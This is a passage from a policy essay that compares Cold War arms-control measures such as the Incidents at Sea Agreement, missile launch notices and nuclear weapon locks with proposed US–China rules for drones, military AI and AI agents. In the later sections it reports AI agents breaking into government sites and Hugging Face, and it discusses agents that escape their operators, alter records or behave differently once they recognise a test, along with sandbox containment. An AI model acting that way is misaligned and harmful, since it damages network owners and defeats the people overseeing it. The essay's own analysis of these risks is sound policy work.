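- Ships must stay well clear of the other side's ships. A ship that follows another to watch it must keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it.
- Ships must not hinder the other side's formations, or ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies under way. Formations must not manoeuvre in recognised shipping lanes.
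- Nobody may simulate an attack. Ships must not launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges, and aircraft must not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- Ships in sight of each other must use agreed signals, including a warning when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Each side must give notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft.

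The agreement set no minimum distance, so captains had to judge what "well clear" meant. They could judge better if they knew what the other ship intended, and in the agreement's first year the two navies worked out a system of short signals. The Federation of American Scientists quotes later examples from a 2008 US Navy instruction. UY2 means that the sender is preparing missile exercises, and ZL3 means that the sender has received a signal but not understood it.

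Collision rules largely enforce themselves, as a simple model shows. Suppose two captains are on crossing courses and neither wants to look weak by turning away. With made-up scores, a captain who turns while the other holds course gets −1, and the one who holds gets +1. Each gets 0 if both turn and −10 if they collide. Without a rule, and if both captains reason alike, the stable outcome is that each holds course one time in ten, so one meeting in a hundred ends in a collision. The collision regulations require the ship that has the other on its right-hand side to turn. A captain who expects the other to hold course does best to turn, and one who expects the other to turn does best to hold, so neither gains by breaking the rule as long as both know it and can see each other.

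A ban on mock attacks has no such automatic support, because a pilot who buzzes a ship usually faces no immediate consequences. INCSEA relied on later complaints to deal with these breaches. Each navy sent its complaints to the other through naval attachés (officers posted to embassies), and delegations met once a year to review how the agreement was working.

At the first of these meetings, the two sides agreed that the rules should also deal with nonmilitary ships. In a protocol signed in Washington on 22 May 1973, each promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. The protocol protected merchant ships from the two navies but imposed no duties on merchant crews.

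### Fewer incidents, by American accounts

The usual figures are a hundred incidents a year before the agreement and forty a year two years after it took effect. Pedrozo takes them from an article by a retired American admiral, Eric McVadon, and does not explain what counted as an incident or who counted them. This could matter a good deal, because the agreement may have changed what captains reported. After 1972 they had a formal way to complain, which may have led them to report incidents they would previously have ignored. They may also have settled more small disputes by signal and reported fewer of them.

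Other assessments, all American, also report a decline in incidents but give no figures. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, relies on a 1985 study by Sean Lynn-Jones in concluding that INCSEA made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe but did not end them. Winkler's history of the agreement also finds a steep fall in the number and severity of incidents, and the US Navy's 2008 instruction credits INCSEA with greatly reducing friction.

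Relations were improving when incidents fell, but evidence from the early 1980s counts against détente as the cause. Détente was over by then, yet Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that this part of Soviet-American relations was "getting better rather than worse", and in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposite sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them and gives INCSEA part of the credit. A single crisis without serious incidents is weak evidence that the agreement worked, because commanders who think war is possible have reason to be careful even without an agreement. But a mock attack would have been most dangerous in this kind of situation.

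Some historians are more critical of the agreement. Zhang argues in *Beyond Competition*, an essay drawing on American records of the negotiations, that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic aims, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. This description seems right, but the outcome was hardly a failure. INCSEA left each navy free to follow and watch the other, and both went on doing so at safer distances.

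The agreement also did not address the two countries' legal disputes. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped American ships in the Black Sea off Crimea, in a dispute over rights of passage near the Soviet coast. According to the Fox News opinion piece *Team Obama should take the Reagan approach to rising tensions*, the two governments addressed this dispute in a separate joint statement in September 1989, which based navigation rights on the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention.

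### Why it lasted

Naval officers ran the agreement instead of career diplomats, which Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) counts among the reasons for its success. The officers knew how a ship handles and what a reckless manoeuvre looks like from the bridge. They also got to know each other. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes how, during the first review, the Soviet admiral Alekseyev went around Washington praising the honesty of the American admiral Weinel. Their rapport rested on false pretences, as the title suggests, but the talks that followed produced the 1973 protocol.

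The two navies kept their complaints quiet. Before 1972, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *Pravda* had often carried accusing headlines about incidents at sea. Afterwards, Winkler writes in his U.S. Naval Institute article, the American navy's staff had a rubber stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for the papers it prepared for the reviews. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and promise to punish him. Schoette called this "an unheard of event in the history of arms control dialogues". The admiral would have found it much harder to make that admission in front of reporters.

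The agreement did not require either side to give up a ship, a weapon or a mission, so they did not have to argue over the balance of forces. It also needed no inspectors, because the crew of a ship endangered by a manoeuvre had seen it happen. Both navies also wanted free use of the world's oceans. Pedrozo adds that the agreement raised the Soviet navy's prestige at home by giving it a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which the Soviet army lacked.

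The meetings continued through the early 1980s, when détente had ended and Washington had suspended all its other contacts with the Soviet military. The one notable interruption came in 1985, after an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, was killed in East Germany. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed that year's May review, and the two navies held it in November.

### The weaker US–China versions

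On paper, the United States and China now have most of what INCSEA contained. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up confidential annual talks and borrowed many provisions from the 1972 INCSEA text. The American side kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because they sounded like the Cold War. The 1998 agreement had no signalling system.

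Navies in the western Pacific developed common signals separately, through a regular gathering called the Western Pacific Naval Symposium. The symposium considered a multilateral INCSEA in 1994 and dropped the idea, but its continued work on signals produced the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which 21 navies endorsed at Qingdao, China, in April 2014. In November that year the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on safe behaviour at sea that referred to the code and discouraged simulated attacks. They added rules for encounters between aircraft ten months later.

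These agreements have not worked nearly as well as INCSEA. On 1 April 2001, three years after the first agreement, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and China held the American crew for eleven days after an emergency landing. Officials discussed the collision in the 1998 forum, but their special meeting did not take place until September. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels obstructed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, and two of them tried to snag the cable it was towing. The 2014 documents did not end such encounters. CNAS cites a near-collision in 2018 and a dangerous approach in the Taiwan Strait in 2023.

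Part of the trouble is legal. Coastal states have economic rights up to 200 miles offshore, and China claims that these rights also let it restrict foreign military activity there. The United States considers those waters open to its navy. The Soviet Union had a large ocean-going fleet and mostly wanted the same freedom as the Americans, whereas China would prefer American surveillance ships to leave.

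Only one of the five vessels that harassed the *Impeccable* belonged to the Chinese navy. Two belonged to civilian government agencies and two were cargo ships. Pedrozo found that civilian agencies accounted for the great majority of Chinese interference between 2005 and 2009. A navy-to-navy agreement could not bind these agencies, and a protocol like the one of 1973 would not have helped, because that protocol protected civilian ships without regulating them. Any AI agreement that covered only the two armed forces would have a similar gap.

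The most serious explanation is that the danger may be deliberate. Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he believed Chinese forces had orders to be more aggressive. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, argues that Beijing hopes to discourage American operations near China by making them look riskier. Rules for avoiding collisions are self-enforcing only if both sides want to avoid the risk, so better rules will not change much if one side is using that risk to drive the other away.

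Winkler suggests replacing the present agreements between defence ministries with one between the two governments, as INCSEA was. He thinks the lower status of the present agreements helps explain why Beijing has found it easy to order its ministry to break off contact. A government-level agreement might keep the annual meetings going, but if Paparo is right about pilots' orders, it would not by itself change them. Publicity is another obstacle, since each side now tends to learn of the other's complaints through social media.

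American officials long resisted asking for a full INCSEA with China. In 2011 Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, told the *Financial Times*, "We have one. It is called the rules of the road". Pedrozo feared in 2012 that such an agreement would treat the Chinese navy as an equal when it had no aircraft carriers and the US Navy had eleven. That objection is weaker now that China has put three carriers into service, but his point about civilian vessels still holds.

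### Rules for craft without crews

In June 2023 Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on INCSEA. Kahn (2023) argues in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* that existing military practice assumes humans make decisions on the spot or at least in real time, so governments have no settled procedure for an accident involving a machine that acted by itself. She wants them to agree on basic guidelines, who is responsible and ways to back down after an accident, while military AI is still developing and easier to shape.

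On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone crashed. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was still in force between the United States and Russia, but it defines an aircraft as a manned military craft. Shugart, a retired submarine officer, concludes that the Russian pilot's conduct would have broken the agreement only if the drone had carried a crew.

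Amending that definition might not have saved the drone, because the pilot seems to have meant to interfere with it. In his CNAS report, Shugart concedes that confidence-building measures would probably not have prevented the collision. He also cites the border between India and China, where troops clashed with deadly results in 2020 despite several agreements limiting military activity there. But the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, so the agreements may have kept the death toll down.

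The US–China documents have similar gaps. The 2014 memorandum's definition of warships seems to exclude uncrewed ones. The memorandum discourages shining lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but does not mention blinding a drone's cameras or jamming the link to its operator. The international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout, which an uncrewed boat cannot do in the usual sense. CUES gives ships no way to communicate with an uncrewed vessel.

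Shugart proposes three steps, each more ambitious than the last. Washington could declare, perhaps together with allies, that its own drones will follow the existing rules. It could then negotiate small amendments with China that extend those rules to uncrewed craft. The third step would add a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft, areas where drones would operate only unarmed, and a way to signal that a drone has escaped its operator's control. A ship that cannot steer already gives a similar signal, showing two red lights, one above the other, to warn others to keep away.

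Before publishing, Shugart tested the options in a wargame with Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, set six years ahead, in which China moves into disputed waters and airspace in the South China Sea and the United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both countries deploy large numbers of aerial drones, uncrewed boats and small submarines, some operated remotely and some run by AI. The experts who played concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refuses them or agrees and then ignores them.

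Shugart gave Breaking Defense three reasons. The United States would lose little, because it would probably program its drones to behave this way anyway. A public declaration would set the terms of later talks and put pressure on Beijing. And if Chinese drones behave erratically, American ones will not add to the confusion, much as a careful driver has fewer accidents even when others drive recklessly.

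The driving comparison is persuasive for accidents. But a promise to do what the United States would have done anyway, though it may be easy to make, gives Beijing little evidence of restraint, and Shugart himself allows that an American declaration might make China more suspicious. One game with invited experts also cannot measure how many collisions the rules would prevent, but the players did run into problems, one of which complicates the whole idea.

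Drones may be useful in a crisis because a country can lose one without losing a life. Shugart calls them a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a way to push back or absorb a blow without starting a war. After the Black Sea collision, for example, the United States protested but did not retaliate. If new rules protected drones as strictly as crewed aircraft, a government that wanted to show resolve might have to choose between doing nothing and risking people. The game suggested that both sides might drop the rules in a full crisis for this reason. Shugart therefore expects the rules to help most in ordinary times, when fewer accidents would mean fewer crises. His draft lets either side exempt its drones at any time from every rule except the ban on nuclear weapons.

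### Human control of military decisions

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on a general principle for military AI but not on detailed rules. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this narrow commitment in their published accounts of the meeting.

The November 2026 understanding covers more but is much less well documented. Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. Reuters quoted him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's name for AI). He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later spoke of no "major military operation" starting without a human.

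The difference between these versions matters for air defence systems such as Patriot, which can react to incoming missiles with very little human input. A rule that humans must take part in *any* military decision might require an officer to approve every shot, while a rule covering only major operations might not affect air defence at all. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that a commander planned the operation, or that someone pressed a button a few seconds after the computer recommended it.

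Bessent is the only official on record in these accounts as confirming that the leaders discussed the military point. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned it. In the fuller Xinhua version quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Xi calls for AI to remain always under human control but does not mention military decisions, which is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Trump told reporters about "joint guardrails" and, in Shenzhen, opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. By late November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

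Monitoring would be very hard even with good will on both sides. CNAS considers it difficult to verify whether a drone is running by itself or under remote control, and which instructions its programmers gave it for an emergency. A rival can check a drone's position, its markings, what it broadcasts and how it behaves near others, according to CNAS. INCSEA dealt almost entirely with this kind of visible conduct, such as whether a destroyer kept its distance. Nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

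Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI advice. He also said that China's military wants AI in order to decide faster than its opponents, which makes slow human review a disadvantage. Liao recommends working out concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or prolong a war. Officers from the two sides could do this together without revealing their systems, and would at least learn whether they mean the same thing by human involvement.

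### Agents inside networks

Software agents are a harder case than drones. In 2026, according to Veja, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, and reports of similar episodes at other laboratories followed. A code of conduct for agents would have to account for three differences from conditions at sea.

INCSEA applied only on the high seas, which belonged to nobody, and the Black Sea bumping incident shows how quickly encounters became harder to manage near a coast. Every computer has an owner, so rules for how one government's AI agents should behave inside the other's networks would be rules for trespassing. Neither government is likely to sign them, because doing so would either concede that it breaks in or restrict its own intelligence services. A code could more easily cover accidents and shared places, such as public websites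 and rented servers.

Ships are also visible and identifiable. A destroyer is recognizable even if it hides its flag, and its captain knows that the other crew is watching. An AI agent on a network may look like any other visitor, and its traffic may come from rented machines in a third country. The network's owner may not notice it for days, or may never learn who sent it.

The third difference is who bears the harm. A collision hurts both captains, which is why captains follow the rules of the road. When an agent breaks into a server, the harm falls on the server's owner, and the agent's operator may bear none. The operator's own government would have to punish the operator, as the Soviet admiral promised to punish his pilot.

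| INCSEA rule | Nearest rule for agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stay well clear of the other side's ships | Keep agents out of hospital systems, power-grid controls and nuclear command | An agent may not recognise the system it has entered |
| Do not simulate attacks | Do not test break-in skills on machines that can reach the internet | Outsiders learn of a breach only when a test goes wrong |
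| Use agreed signals | Attach a verifiable identity to an agent's traffic | An attacker will leave it off |
| Review incidents privately each year | Let technical staff compare records in private | Companies hold the records, and an agent may have altered them |

The signalling rule looks the most promising. An agent's developer could keep a secret key and publish a matching public one. The agent would use the secret key to attach a hard-to-forge code to each request, and any website could check the code against the public key. A Chinese site owner could then tell that a visitor came from a particular American company's test. The rule would not expose an attacker who sends no code, but the navies' signals did not expose submarines that were hiding either, and they still helped captains who wanted to avoid a collision.

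The two governments could complement it with a standard message that any identified agent must obey by disconnecting within, say, ten seconds. Many websites already publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, but compliance is voluntary and some operators ignore it. The agent would have to respond without human involvement, because it can log in, copy a password and move to another machine before anyone reads a warning. Unlike the promise about human control, this rule would let a foreign site check compliance directly, by sending the message to an identified agent and timing the response.

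Neither rule would be enough for an agent that has escaped its operator's control, because the agent might ignore the message or stop identifying itself. Its operator would have to send the warning, probably through the AI incident channel. The signals would help in a probably more common case, in which a company has misconfigured a test and both the company and the owner of the foreign network want the agent to stop.

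## Advance notice, information exchange and shared safety technology

INCSEA required each navy to announce dangerous exercises three to five days ahead. Proposals for AI often group this kind of notice with regular exchanges of information and help in making a rival's technology safer, but the three differ in what the sender gives away. A notice concerns one act, such as a missile test, and is of little use to a spy once the act is over. A regular exchange continues whether or not anything unusual is happening, so the recipient gradually learns how the sender works. Safety know-how changes what the recipient can build, and the sender cannot take it back.

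### Notice of missile launches

Two special working groups under the SALT delegations prepared the Accidents Measures Agreement and the first hotline upgrade side by side, and the governments signed both in Washington on 30 September 1971. According to the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, each side promised to:

- maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, "as it deems necessary";
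- tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war, and try to make the weapon harmless;
- tell the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, and this could lead to war;
- announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

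The 1971 agreement did not require either government to explain how it guarded its weapons, and only the missile clause required advance notice. The clauses on accidents and unidentified objects resemble the two kinds of AI warning that American and Chinese officials were discussing in September 2026, one about a government's own system and one about a rogue system detected anywhere. But the 1971 agreement required the warnings, while Bessent said only that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

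The missile clause set no minimum period of notice and did not cover tests inside the launching country, so Moscow did not have to announce a missile fired from Kazakhstan to its test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* notes that the earlier agreements covered "some, but not all" launches. From May 1988, each side had to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the date, the launch area and the area of impact. By then the two countries had opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to handle routine notices, leaving the hotline for the heads of government.

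A launch notice is useful because the other side will probably see the launch anyway, and the notice tells them beforehand that it is harmless. But the notice has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible missile. President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike.

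Outsiders can judge compliance with the launch notices fairly well, since both sides tracked each other's missiles, but they cannot judge how faithfully the two governments reported accidents and false alarms, because a failure to report would usually leave no public trace.

### Notice of troop exercises

A military exercise can hide preparations for an attack. Warsaw Pact troops held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968 and invaded it in August. The Helsinki notices were meant to make such a surprise harder. The same 35 states tightened the rules considerably in the Stockholm document of September 1986.

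| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops for landings from the sea or by parachute |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days, plus a yearly calendar of planned exercises |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 kilometres wide along its European frontiers | Everything west of the Urals |
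| Foreign observers | Voluntary invitations | Compulsory invitations from 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings |
| Inspection | None | Within 36 hours of a request, with no right of refusal, up to three a year in each state |

Western governments generally followed the Helsinki rules and often announced smaller exercises voluntarily. The Soviet Union announced most of its large manoeuvres but rarely invited Western observers. In 1981 it announced a very large exercise, Zapad-81, while the Solidarity trade union was challenging the communist government in neighbouring Poland. The American government later called the notice a violation because it omitted required details such as the number of troops. Even a complete notice would not have reassured the Poles, since the exercise was at least partly meant to intimidate them.

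The thresholds, which counted troops, also did not cover one of the exercises that worried Moscow most. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in Able Archer, an exercise that consisted mainly of headquarters staff exchanging messages. Some Soviet officials reportedly feared that it was cover for a real attack, though historians dispute how seriously they took the idea.

Compliance improved after Stockholm. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. Gorbachev wanted better relations, so the improvement was not due to the rules alone. But because the rules led neighbours to expect every large exercise to appear on a calendar, an unannounced concentration of troops stood out and gave them an early reason to ask questions and, after 1986, to send inspectors.

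### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, when U.S. officials worried that a rogue officer, an ally or a thief might use one of the weapons.

Washington had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would be as deadly as an authorised one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech at an arms control conference, which let Soviet specialists learn of the idea without a formal offer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that the United States also shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the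 early 1960s. They say this was possible because both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. Outsiders do not know how much Soviet controls owed to this help.

Washington was more cautious with other countries. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American policymakers feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, increasing the total risk. RAND also thinks a lack of earlier contact between specialists impeded cooperation with both Pakistan and China, although circumstances otherwise tended to favour sharing.

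In a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when a state can pass safety technology to a rival. As Hatz summarises it, he compared successful and failed American efforts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China, and found that the key factors were the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. A simple device can be explained in a speech or a short paper, but a complex one requires engineers to work together, and they may have to look at each other's equipment and ask detailed questions. Each answer might reveal something about the weapons, so two governments that both want safer arsenals may still be unable to help each other.

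This conclusion rests on few cases, and they differ in more than complexity and trust. Still, the American experience with China seems to fit. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the two countries began cooperating on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil safety and security soon after they resumed relations in the early 1970s. Their specialists therefore knew each other, but decades of civil exchange did not lead Washington to share its weapon locks. Trust can also decline. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts were still meeting at the centre in July 2026, without their governments.

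### Notice of AI training runs and releases

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) gives an early systematic list of confidence-building measures for military AI. The measures include academic dialogues, a code of conduct, common testing standards, shared civilian research and a version of the autonomous incidents agreement that Kahn proposed two years later. Horowitz and Scharre offered them as ideas for study, without advocating any, and listed the drawbacks of each. One drawback of several measures is that they would make a rival's military AI more effective as well as less accident-prone.

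Proposals for advance notice of large training runs came later, from writers more worried about companies' models than about drones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a plan in stages. In the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds, so that neither mistakes rapid progress for imminent aggression. The plan goes on to much more demanding measures, including a ban on training above a strict limit.

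The case for giving notice of training runs is weaker than the case for giving notice of missile launches. A missile launch sets off alarms on the other side within minutes, whereas a training run is unlikely to alarm anyone on the day it begins. Notice might even cause the alarm it is supposed to prevent, by revealing to Beijing that an American company has started a very large run.

Advance notice of a training run could also reveal a company's computing capacity and schedule to its rivals. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a company reports a run of 10²⁷ operations that will last 100 days. That is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If each chip manages 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, the company is using about 116,000 chips. A rival would then know the size of the cluster and when it will be free again, and could guess when the new model will appear. A notice saying only that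 a run above 10²⁷ operations will begin this quarter would reveal much less, but it would also be less reassuring.

Advance notice of a model release gives away little, because the model will soon be public anyway. If the model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a week's warning would give utilities and hospitals in the other country time to install updates. The main drawback is that a rival company could learn the date and rush out its own model first.

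The AI activity most like a missile test toward the other country is a test of an agent's hacking ability on machines with some connection to the internet. A company could report the test dates and the addresses its agents would use, so that a Chinese network owner who saw strange logins would know whom to ask. The notice would reveal that the company tests for hacking ability, which is already widely known. But it would miss the most worrying cases. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in was supposed to be isolated, so nobody would have announced that it might reach other people's machines. The governments would need to cover isolated tests too, at least with a general notice that some are under way.

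### Exchange of test methods

The exchange of test methods that Bessent expects from the talks could take several forms, each revealing more than the last. An engineer can explain how a test works, hand over the test questions, report how a particular model scored, or let the other side's staff run the test on an unreleased model.

Explaining how a test works is the form of sharing that gives away the least, and it may be quite useful. At a Brookings Institution discussion in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested exchanges on assessing the risk of losing control of a model and on testing systems that behave differently once they recognise a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A method for catching such behaviour helps in testing any model, and sharing it need not reveal anything about the model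 on which it was developed. Sharing still carries some risk, because developers who know how a test works can train a model to pass it.

Test questions are more sensitive. Questions about biological weapons show which steps the sender's experts consider difficult, and questions about attacks on a power grid may show where they think their own grid is weak. RAND adds that a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks could also help train that skill, because a developer can use the tasks as practice and the scoring as feedback. A competitor that saw an unreleased model's scores would learn how far behind it is.

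Letting the other side run its own tests on an unreleased model would give the most reliable information but is the least likely to happen. On 8 September 2026 three American government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of taking output from American models on a large scale to train their own, a practice called distillation. Beijing called the charge groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A foreign tester who sends a model many thousands of questions and keeps the answers is collecting output in much the same way, so American companies would probably refuse.

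CNAS made a more modest proposal for military AI in 2021, suggesting that governments publish how they test their systems but not what the systems can do. The United States had already taken a similar approach to legal reviews of new weapons, promoting the practice abroad without sharing the reviews. Publishing test procedures would show a rival that a testing process exists, but not that anyone follows it, since a government could announce strict tests and skip them in private.

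### Incident reports

A regular incident report can leave out more than an emergency warning because nobody has to act on it immediately. A company could describe what kind of system misbehaved, what it did and how staff noticed, without naming the victim or explaining the flaw that let the agent in. The most sensitive part may be how staff noticed, since the operators of a hostile agent would want to know which of its actions led to its detection.

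Kyle Chan told the Brookings audience that the two countries should begin with "selective sharing", including discussions of incidents based on public information, and build from there. Neither side would have to reveal anything at first. Technical staff in both capitals could each write a report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, using only published facts. Comparing the reports would show whether they agree on what counts as serious. Bucknall and colleagues favour a common definition of an AI incident so that each country can collect reports at home in a form the other can read.

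China may have more practical experience than the United States with AI incident reporting. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing regulations on AI systems required some form of it, and suggested that American officials could learn from how the schemes worked. That would reverse the usual pattern, in which the United States shares know-how with a country eager to learn, and might make the exchange easier for Beijing to accept.

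Exchanging totals, such as the number of serious incidents each quarter, would reveal even less, but the figures would be hard to interpret. A country that looks harder for incidents would report more of them and appear more careless. The two navies avoided some of this problem because each could report the other's conduct. The victim of an AI incident may not know that an agent was responsible, so most reports would have to come from the country responsible for the agent, which has a reason to keep quiet.

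James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong framework for AI at this stage. According to China Daily, he cited differences in how the two countries see the risks and a lack of the data such negotiations need, and he suggested working on standards, principles and guidelines instead. The lack of data is a good reason for incident reports, since a few years of them would give later negotiators some of that data.

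### Shared safety research

The main objection to joint safety research is that it makes AI more capable as well as safer. RAND gives several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can be used equally to teach it to refuse dangerous requests or to teach it Communist Party ideology, and it makes the model more useful either way. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs were no safer, but developers with fewer chips, such as Chinese companies under export controls, could build them more easily.

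RAND compares safety techniques to seat belts and brakes, which may encourage a driver to go faster. Suppose Chinese organisations run 100 high-risk AI systems, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of an accident that harms Americans, so that one accident is expected each year. If an American technique halves the risk from each system, the expected number falls to 0.5 as long as the number of systems stays the same. If the technique leads Chinese organisations to run 300 systems, the expected number rises to 1.5. American officials worried about the same effect when they decided not to share permissive action links (PALs) with Pakistan.

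Defenders of cooperation reply that skilled Chinese researchers will make most of the same discoveries anyway, so secrecy only delays them. RAND partly agrees but answers that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. Both arguments concern secret knowledge, but much safety research is public. Joint work on published methods would therefore give away little that China could not already read, though contact with the people who invented a method can still teach things that the paper leaves out. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although Americans do most of this work without foreign co-authors.

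Rivals can reduce the risks of cooperation by choosing the subject carefully. Bucknall and colleagues consider four such risks. Joint research might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or let the rival do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. They judge that protocols and research on ways to check claims about AI systems carry less of this risk than shared computing infrastructure or joint evaluations of models. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Methods for confirming how much compute a training run used probably would not make any model more capable, but developing them could expose details of each country's chips and data centres. Inspections in other fields have raised the same problem. Bucknall and colleagues do not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area, so the areas they rank as least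 risky may not be the ones where cooperation would help most.

Protocols also carry risks. Countries and companies often use international standards to favour their own products, and a Chinese or American delegation could try to do the same with an AI safety standard.

Ding's findings suggest looking for techniques simple enough to explain in a short paper. Hatz notes that his work bears on proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". A lock that stopped a model from running without authorisation would involve the chips, the software and the weights, so sharing one would require far more contact between engineers than sharing an early PAL did. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for protecting a model's weights from theft. But an American who helps a Chinese company protect its weights from criminals also helps it keep out American intelligence agencies, whereas explaining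 PALs to Soviet officials did not make any American task harder.

Containment looks more promising. In October Sheehan asked how to build sandboxes that would hold these models. Sandboxes are the closed environments in which developers test agents. After the Hugging Face break-in, this is a practical problem for American companies as well as Chinese ones. The general lessons would fit in a few pages. One example is that a test machine should have no route to the internet, not even a filtered one. A company could share those lessons and keep the details of its own sandbox secret, much as American officials described a lock in 1962 without giving away the codes. Better sandboxes might encourage developers to test more dangerous agents, but they would also protect the people whose computers those agents might otherwise reach.

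## What the SALT agreements limited and what they missed

Unlike the notice rules, SALT set numerical limits on weapons. The talks began in November 1969, and on 26 May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the five-year Interim Agreement on missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them, but a launcher count does not show how many warheads each missile carries, and that number multiplied during the 1970s.

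### The freeze on launchers

The *Interim Agreement* (Federation of American Scientists, 1972) barred both sides from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those under construction. The United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618. At sea, the United States could go from 656 launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but each addition had to replace an older launcher. The Soviet Union used this option in full, and by November 1978 it had 950 submarine launchers and only 1,398 on land, while the American numbers had not changed, according to agreed figures in Federation of American Scientists (1979).

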